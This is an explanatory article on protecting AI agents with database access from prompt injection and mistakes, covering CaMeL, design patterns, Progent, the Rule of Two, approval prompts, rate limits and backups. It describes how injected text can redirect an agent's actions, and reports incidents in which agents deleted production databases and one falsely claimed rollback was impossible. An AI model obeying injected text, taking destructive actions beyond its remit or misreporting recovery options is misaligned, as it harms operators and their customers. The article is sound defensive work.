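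Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* later identified another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly and has the quarantined model find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model passes it on without seeing it. The attacker has then chosen who receives the document, even though the user chose the action. In the shop, the same attack could change which order the agent cancels.

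### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, keeps the two models and adds a record of each value's origin. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks it to cancel the order that a customer names in a certain ticket. The request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the staff member's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model find the order number and cancels that order.
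2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the ticket and labels it as coming from a customer.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an order number. The program specifies what type of value it expects, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit.
4. The interpreter labels the order number as coming from the ticket, because each value inherits the labels of the values it came from.
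5. Before the cancellation runs, the interpreter checks it against a policy. The shop's policy might accept an order number from a ticket only if the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.
6. If the call passes, the interpreter runs it. Otherwise it blocks the call or asks the staff member to approve it.

An instruction in a ticket to delete every order has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes orders. Text in a ticket can still lead to the wrong order number, so the policy check is necessary.

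The check resembles the ownership check in the shop's narrow tool, but the labels allow finer distinctions. A policy could let staff cancel any order whose number they type themselves but reject the same number when it comes from a stranger's ticket. An ordinary tool receives only the number, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

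CaMeL does not try to stop text from misleading people, so a poisoned document can still lead to a false summary. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak. In one, an attacker triggers an error in the program, and whether the program stops reveals something about the data. Side channels mainly threaten confidentiality, so for an operator worried about damage, the more important limit is that the policy in the fifth step has to be right.

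### How much does a fixed plan prevent?

CaMeL is one of several designs that fix the plan before any model reads outside text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current types of model, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

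| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the data has no effect; a hostile user can still request a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
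| Dual LLM | The quarantined model reads, and the privileged model acts | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence that first query |

The value of a fixed plan depends on how narrow its tools are. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that tidies files commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan to "run one query" would let the shop's original agent delete the orders table.

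Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the patterns to an agent that answers questions from a database. In the safer version, the model writes an SQL query and code to analyse the results, and no model reads the rows. This would have stopped the stored attack on the job marketplace, which depended on the model reading a job posting and then writing a second query. But the agent can no longer look at the results and decide it needs a better query. A sales analyst could often accept this and rephrase the question. The pattern does not help when the person asking is the attacker, so the agent still needs a read-only database role.

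Context minimisation addresses hostile users more directly. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a huge discount. The model turns the message into a search for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the demand for a discount, from the context before the model writes its reply.

### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

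A plan written in advance does not suit a task where the agent must learn something before it can decide what to do. For example, a bug-fixing agent that never sees the bug report has to guess what is broken. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets information reach the acting model only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for an instruction. It also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

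They built three agents in this way and attacked each with injected text:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In the shopping test, a quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The acting model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. A single hostile review can therefore shift the scores a little, but it cannot pass the agent an instruction to leave the page.

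Bug reports were harder to reduce to numbers. The quarantined model returns a bug category, a difficulty estimate and the positions of suspicious lines of code. A second model, which has not seen the report, writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one, but can return only its number. An attacker who controls the judge can at most select the worst of three plans that the attacker did not write. The defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language detail in real bug reports.

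The shop's tickets are closer to reviews than to bug reports. A quarantined model could read each ticket and return an order number and one of four request types (order status, cancellation, refund or other). Ordinary code would then call the matching tool, which checks who owns the order. The quarantined model could also draft the reply, and the software could show the draft to staff without the acting component reading it.

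Under this design, an attacker could still choose the action through a hostile ticket, but only from a list that every customer may already use. The attacker would therefore have about the same options as a customer who lies in an ordinary ticket. The design doesn't prevent false refund claims, and Jacob and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that use false information rather than instructions.

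### Putting the rule in the database

All of these designs require developers to rebuild the agent. Summers and colleagues propose data flow control, which puts the control in the database instead so that it covers every agent that connects. An ordinary permission determines whether a role may use a table, while a data flow policy also considers which stored rows contributed to a result or change. Their early version, FlowGuard, enforces these policies by rewriting each query before it runs.

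One type of FlowGuard policy governs updates. In the paper's example, a user's status may change to "verified" only if it was previously "created", and FlowGuard leaves any other row unchanged. The shop could use the same mechanism to stop an agent from approving a refund on an order that hasn't been returned. The rule would apply even if the model wrote the SQL itself.

Another policy is meant to keep injected prompts from reaching the agent. Every table gets a column that records whether each row has been cleaned. New text from users and agents starts as unclean, and a query returns only results that come entirely from clean rows. An agent reading the product catalogue would then not see a hostile description that a merchant had just added.

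The policy depends on how a row becomes clean. Summers and colleagues suggest having a person review it or checking it for certain text patterns. The pattern check is a form of detection, and an attacker can write text to get past it. If the shop's staff had to approve each ticket before the agent could read it, the agent would save them less work. The policy suits text that changes rarely, such as product descriptions, better than it suits an inbox.

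FlowGuard added almost no delay to most queries in an early test, but that test used only one simple policy, based on how many rows contributed to each result. The version in the paper checks each query separately. Tracking data across a series of queries, or from the database into other tools, remains a research problem.

### Separating the reader from the sender in OpenClaw

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured how much separation helps an existing agent. They took 22,899 different attacks from a Microsoft contest in which competitors tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. A single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini resisted 97.2% of them. The researchers then tested the 649 that succeeded against three defences.

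In the isolated version, one agent reads the emails and writes a summary but cannot send anything. A second agent can send email but sees only the summary. The other defence is a structured message, in which the summary has separate fields for the sender, subject, content and any actions to take.

| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100%, because the researchers selected these attacks |
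| Single agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two isolated agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two isolated agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Isolation clearly accounted for most of the improvement over the single agent, but the size of that improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. Models respond partly at random, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. Cheng and Tsao also give no figures for how well the separated agents did their ordinary work.

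The zero in the last row has two causes. The reading agent cannot send email, however persuasive an attack is, because the platform gives it no tool to do so. The sending agent often read text that an attacker had influenced, since the attackers' content got into the summaries 63.7% of the time, but it happened not to obey. Willison's original design would not have let it read a free-text summary. The researchers acknowledge that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive in the structured fields.

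#### Why 649 failures do not prove immunity

As with the zero for Sonnet 4.6 in LogJack, the true success rate could be above zero, here up to about 0.46%. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the set. The contestants wrote their texts to fool a single agent, so they had no reason to write something that would still work on a second model after being summarized.

An attacker who knew about the two-agent design could write attacks specifically for it, as the adaptive attackers did against model-based defences. The set contains no such attacks, and adding another thousand old ones would not test how well the design resists them.

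The attacks also had only one type of goal, sending email. The argument for isolation would still apply if the forbidden tool deleted database rows, but the 0.31% and 0% rates might be different.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues noted that developers had tested CaMeL and similar systems mostly on fixed attacks. They ran an adaptive test of one system, Progent. Progent can work with an existing agent and checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's task and updates them as the agent works, as *AutoDojo* (2026) describes.

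The researchers targeted the rule-writing model with injected text that described the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions. The agent and the rule-writing model both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives average success rates from three runs.

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
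|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted this attack, but the attack may have been weak. The adaptive text was less effective on average than the standard text, probably because the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writing model was also less persuasive to the agent. The email and calendar tasks add nothing to the comparison because the agent did not follow the injections there even without a defence.

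With the protection, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it has an interest in the result, though the researchers acknowledge how little one test can establish.

The June evaluation tested only Progent, so it provides no evidence about how well CaMeL or the other designs it discusses withstand adaptive attacks. It also left out attacks that use only actions the rules already permit. These may matter most for an agent with write access, because it can issue an undeserved refund without breaking any rule about which tools it may call.

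*INFUSE* (2026), a later study, adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run operating-system commands. Neither adaptation measurably improved security across five models, possibly because a single permitted command can still do a great deal of harm. The paper limits its conclusion to its own versions of these defenses, and its version of CaMeL was a simple command filter rather than the full system.

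### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who cannot rebuild an agent around two models need a simpler way to decide whether it is safe to run. A popular test is Willison's "lethal trifecta", the rule against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule covers only data theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

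- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The shop's support agent has all three. The shop could remove any one of them, but each removal would have a different drawback.

| Property removed | Meta's example | Equivalent in the shop |
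|---|---|---|
| A | An internal coding agent reads only material from trusted authors | The agent reads only text written by staff, so it cannot handle tickets |
| B | A web research agent runs in a sandbox without saved logins | The agent works on invented orders, so it cannot help real customers |
| C | A travel assistant asks the user to confirm each booking | The agent looks up orders and drafts replies, and staff make any changes |

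Only the last option leaves the shop with a useful support agent.

#### The disagreement about changing state

Meta's original diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to calling an agent safe when it reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C), because it may do harm even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can write freely, but only to systems that don't matter for security, such as a tightly restricted sandbox cut off from production. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

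The reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". Cline's triage job held no publishing credentials, so a developer could easily have overlooked the shared build cache and decided that the job's agent had A and C but not B. To apply the rule properly, a developer has to consider everything a compromised agent could affect.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. It might browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That order protects against theft, but to prevent damage the agent must lose its write access too, because any hostile text it read earlier is still in its context.

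Meta says the rule does not cover accidents. According to published accounts, the PocketOS agent had read no hostile text, so it had B and C without A, which the rule permits. Meta's example of an internal coding agent with production access has the same two properties, so it would need narrow credentials too.

### What separation leaves open

Untrusted text can still put false values into a fixed plan. If an assistant's plan is to send today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. A policy can check an order number against a customer's account, but there is no similar record for checking a delivery note or the reason for a refund.

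Some plans have to depend on what the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. They call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because no one knows in general which of them can be made secure. A fixed list of choices is enough for the calendar and for most of the shop's tickets. It would not be enough for an agent told to do whatever a client requests by email, because the content of the email has to determine the action. Current systems fall back on asking the user, who may approve without looking closely.

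The labels must also be correct. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so if a staff member pastes a customer's message into a request, the system trusts the customer's words as much as the staff member's. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES, which tracks data much as CaMeL does, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Stored text can be hard to label correctly because the shop's orders table may hold notes from customers, staff and couriers in the same column, with no record of who wrote which.

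Finally, someone has to write the policies. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo relied on separate policies for each group of tasks, and the CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining policies as a burden on users. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to decide which fields their bug-fixing agent should pass on. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has not fully mastered AWS's permission system and is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about such rules. The shop has only a few kinds of request, so its developers could write and test a policy for each. The maker of a general assistant would have to decide which sources may supply each argument of every tool before knowing what any user will ask for.

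## What do human approval, volume limits and undo add?

An undeserved refund for a camera can pass every check in the shop's tools. The shop can still require a person to approve the refund, cap how many changes the agent can make before anyone notices a problem, or keep a way to reverse bad changes. These controls also limit the damage if a developer makes a mistake in a narrow tool or a database role.

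### What a reviewer has to see

With human approval, software pauses an agent before a tool call and asks a person to allow or reject the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most production agents with approval prompts ask about one command or call at a time. A prompt like "Update order status?" doesn't show whether the command will change one order or 2,000,000. To judge a database command, the reviewer needs to see the exact command, whether it will run in test or production, and how many rows it will change.

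Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, its plan command compares the file with the real resources and lists the differences without changing anything. A user can save the plan and later have Terraform carry out exactly those changes.

Databases can produce a similar preview, called a dry run. Software runs the command inside a transaction, counts the changed rows and rolls the transaction back. PostgREST, which gives software access to a PostgreSQL database over the web, has an option for this (PostgREST's *Prefer Header* gives an example), but an administrator has to enable it. A dry run shows only what happens in the database, so it would not reveal that a dispatch agent will read the changed row and book a courier.

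In February 2026, the course platform DataTalks.Club lost its whole production system after its operator approved a deletion without such a preview. The operator, who writes as alexeyondata, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* asking a Claude Code agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent loaded an old copy of Terraform's state file, which records the resources Terraform manages. The copy listed the live platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform to destroy the duplicates, since Terraform had created them. The operator found this logical and did not stop it.

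Terraform normally asks for confirmation before destroying anything, but this command ran with automatic approval. A list of the resources to be destroyed would have included the production database.

### How much does more information help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor a report containing only summary totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

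| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

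More information clearly helped, but reviewers took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They had only a dozen decisions in a session where half the requests were harmful. An employee who sees one harmful request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

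For a refund, the shop's approval prompt could show order 1042 in the live database, one row to change, the new status "refund approved" and the amount, $900. It should also show that the warehouse has no record of a return, because the command looks the same whether or not the customer is honest.

The approval prompt also has to describe the command accurately. Many coding agents write the description that the user approves, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmful command as harmless. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a separate program describe the actual command and tie the approval to it, so that no other command can run under the same approval.

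Weng's prototype shows how hard this is for an agent that can run any command. It let through 10% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary command-line programs without an approval prompt. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, each of which would interrupt the user. Trusting more programs would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through. A narrow tool avoids most of this problem because ordinary code can accurately describe an order number and a status.

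### Habitual approval

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, which suggests that they review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

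Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

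Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so having them review everything it let through would have raised the combined rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no real consequences for them, and a developer might take more care with their own production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and the classifier's 11% miss rate in the same test is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

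Surveys of working developers also suggest that many approvals get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as changing production settings or running destructive commands. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among careful code reviewers (61%) than among everyone else (67%).

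Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These are self-reports and correlations, but they fit the experimental finding that reviewers do better with something concrete to check.

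The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely. Suppose its agent handles 300 tickets a day and makes three tool calls for each. Staff who had to review every call would make 900 decisions a day, almost all about harmless lookups. If 15 of the tickets lead to a refund and staff review only refunds, they would make 15 decisions and could spend several minutes on each.

### Deciding which actions need approval

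Asking less often means sorting actions into those that need approval and those that don't, and developers can get this wrong. Amazon Q Developer, for example, could run find, grep and echo without confirmation. These commands normally search for files, search for text and print text. AWS's bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), responded to reports from the security blog Embrace The Red that prompt injection could exploit this to run an attacker's code. A command like find can also start other programs, so its usual purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. In some cases, invisible characters could also hide the commands from the user.

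AWS began requiring confirmation for those three commands on 17 July 2025. On 29 July it did the same for ping and dig, two network tools that could leak data through the addresses they look up. On 1 August it fixed a related problem in Kiro, another of its coding tools, where changes to settings files could let an attacker run code. Kiro had not asked for confirmation even in its supervised mode, and the fix added confirmation only in that mode.

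MCP servers can label their own tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are not reliable enough to sort actions either. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools from 20 servers by how fully their effects could be reversed. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the server's labels implied a different rating. Ten tools they rated irreversible had a read-only label.

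Their own ratings are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with suggestions from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original ones, and most of the rest were more cautious. Much of the disagreement was over questions such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it. The shop's developers can answer such questions for a few narrow tools, but not for every command an operating system accepts.

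### Volume limits

A volume limit caps how much an agent can change, whatever the reason for the change. Suppose software outside the model allows at most r changed rows per minute, and staff stop the misuse after t minutes. The number of damaged rows is then at most

r × t

If the shop allows 20 rows a minute and staff stop an attack after 10 minutes, the attacker can change at most 200 of the 2,000,000 orders. The shop's original agent could have changed all of them with one command. The limit is much less useful when nobody is watching:

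| Time until staff stop the misuse | Most orders changed at 20 a minute | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 200 | 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 0.06% |
| 8 hours, overnight | 9,600 | 0.48% |
| 3 days, over a long weekend | 86,400 | 4.32% |

OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage without preventing misuse, because they give operators more time to notice the misuse. The shop can add a daily cap and an alarm that sounds when the agent reaches either limit. If the cap is 500 orders a day, an attack over a three-day weekend could change at most 1,500 orders.

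The maximum number of changes also depends on how the software counts them. A simple counter that resets every minute lets an agent change 20 orders just before a reset and 20 more just after it. A 10-minute attack can overlap 11 one-minute periods, so the true maximum is 220 orders. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each has its own counter, the maximum is five times as high.

Some built-in limits do not count rows. MySQL's *Setting Account Resource Limits* describes an hourly cap on the updates an account can issue, but a single update can change every row in a table. PostgREST offers a row limit, and in its documentation's example, a request to delete 14 rows with a limit of 10 fails with an error message that gives the count. But the program that sends the request sets the limit, and PostgREST ignores it unless that program also asks for strict handling. The shop's own software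 would have to add both settings to every request, since an attacker who controlled the model could leave them out.

Microsoft uses an all-or-nothing limit in Entra Connect, which copies changes in a company's user directory to Microsoft's cloud. By default, if an update would delete more than 500 objects, the software stops before deleting any of them and emails an administrator. This is better than a rate limit at stopping a single large mistake, because a rate limit would still let the first few deletions through. But an attacker who kept each update to 500 deletions would not trigger it.

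*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends giving an agent separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful write. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, hand over to a person or roll back its work. The operator, not the model, has to set the acceptable level of risk for each system.

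#### What a row count misses

A limit on the number of changed rows doesn't account for how important each row is. The attack on the job marketplace changed one email address, which was enough to take over an account. In a shop's database, one row might hold the price of a popular product or the bank account that receives customers' payments. Deleting a whole table may count as one command and zero changed rows. Volume limits therefore work best alongside a database role that cannot alter the database's structure or access its most important rows.

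For refunds, the shop should limit the total dollar amount as well as the number of rows. At $900 each, 200 false refunds would cost $180,000, whereas a cap of $2,000 a day would stop the agent after two. However, an attacker could use up the day's allowance with a few hostile tickets and delay honest customers' refunds. Staff could then approve further refunds by hand.

The scoped role already restricts an ordinary customer to a few recent orders. To change 200 orders, an attacker would need at least 67 accounts with three recent orders each. So the volume limit mainly protects the shop against many hostile tickets at once, or against a bug that disables the ownership check.

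### Reversing a change in the database

A database can easily cancel a transaction before it commits and its changes become permanent, but agents often miss this chance. When Waghmare and Sufi tested an MCP server for SQLite, each update had already committed by the time the tool returned its result, so a later rollback command had no effect.

Reversing a committed change requires a record of the old values. The test software saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, then ran a reverse update that applied only if nobody had changed the row since. This restored the original value in every case without a later edit. If there was a later edit, the reverse update did nothing, which preserved the newer value but left a person to resolve the conflict.

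Restoring everything to an earlier state is simpler but can destroy legitimate work. In a test with files, an agent edited a document and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. In a test with a database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. The undo would still have passed a check that only compared the database with its earlier state.

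Many databases offer point-in-time recovery, which uses a full backup and a log of every later change to rebuild the database as it stood at any moment the log covers. Suppose an attacker starts changing orders at 10:00 and staff stop the attack at 10:10. If the shop returns its live database to 9:59, it also loses every genuine order placed since then. It could instead rebuild the 9:59 version as a separate copy and restore only the 200 damaged orders from it, but it would need a record of which rows the agent changed.

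Delayed deletion makes recovery even easier, because the service hides the data for a set period before erasing it. Railway extended delayed deletion to its API after the PocketOS accident. The agent's credential should not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash, because an attacker could use that permission to erase the data immediately.

A database branch keeps the agent's changes away from the live data until someone accepts them. The branch starts as a copy of the database, and many systems store only the differences, so a copy is quick to create and takes little storage. An agent can test a new table structure on a branch, and a developer can delete it if the result is wrong. Branches suit development work better than customer support, where a customer expects the real order to change.

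### Backups the agent cannot delete

All of these methods fail if the attacker can delete the stored copies. When the agent destroyed the DataTalks.Club system, the automated database snapshots disappeared too. AWS found a copy that the operator could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of student answers.

alexeyondata then set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and turned on versioning for the backup files, which keeps earlier versions if someone deletes them. He also turned on deletion protection, but noted that a command can switch it off. An agent with an administrator's credential could therefore remove that protection before deleting the database. Separate backups are safer if they also require a credential that the agent does not have.

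Some services sell backups that nobody can alter or delete. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) says that even someone with the account administrator's credential can't alter or delete the company's write-once backups. Snowflake is promoting a product, but the reasoning is sound. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, so the last copy of the data should be somewhere those permissions don't reach. Such a backup matters more to the shop than any other kind of undo, because the shop's leftover cloud token can delete the ordinary backups.

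A protected backup is useful only if the team can restore it. DataTalks.Club now rebuilds its database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on the copy to check that it works. A team should not rely on the agent to report whether recovery is possible. Tianzhou (2026) recounts in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that Replit's agent deleted a user's database and then told him that rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

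### Research on agents that can undo their actions

In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, software that runs an agent's actions, then lets the user judge the results and undo any action that turns out to be wrong. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX aims to limit the possible damage in advance.

Later systems extended undo to tasks with many steps, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans each step of a task together with an action that would compensate for it, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. STRATUS, from 2026, has an undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them when a change makes the system worse. POLAR itself looks for steps that would reverse an action before the action runs, and rejects the action if they are inadequate.

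These systems mainly address failures rather than attacks. A language model helps write SagaLLM's compensating actions, so an injection might corrupt the undo plan along with the original task. Using ordinary software to save the old state is safer. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) does this for files by storing the old contents before each write.

Undo is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only correct an agent's own memory, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment was rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always remove text from a model's context, but whether it can reverse a change in the outside world depends on the action.

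Waghmare and Sufi's five classes turn this into a rule for when an agent should ask permission. The shop's actions might fall into them as follows:

| Class | Example in the shop | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Putting an order on hold, if software saved the old status and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
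| Compensable | Booking a courier that the shop can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or set a budget in advance |
| Hard to recover | Deleting a table that staff would have to restore from a backup | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing one customer's address to another | Never act without a person's approval |

An action classed as restorable can still do serious harm, so it still needs a volume limit. An agent could put every order on hold on the busiest day of the year, and the shop would lose sales even if it later restored each status exactly.

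### What cannot be undone

A message cannot be undone once someone has read it. The shop can email a correction, but the customer has already seen the other person's address. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving the old state before every destructive action, acknowledges that this does not work for sent emails, published messages and many calls to outside services. It recommends human approval for those.

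A payment can sometimes be reversed, but often only with the recipient's help. If the shop refunds $900 to a dishonest customer, it can ask for the money back, but the customer can ignore the request. A publisher can withdraw a bad software package, such as the altered Cline release, but that does not remove it from computers that have already installed it.

The shop can keep undo possible for a while for some of these actions by delaying them. Its software could hold each outgoing email for 10 minutes and each refund until the next morning. If staff notice an attack in that time, they can cancel everything in the queue. Honest customers have to wait a little longer, and the delay gives no protection once it ends.

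Slow corruption can also become permanent. An attacker who changes a few delivery addresses a day stays below any reasonable volume limit and may go unnoticed until the last clean backup has expired. Even backups that no one can delete will then contain the changes. Keeping one backup from each month for a year would preserve an older, clean copy. But some customers will have moved since that copy was made, so staff would still have to work out which later changes were genuine.
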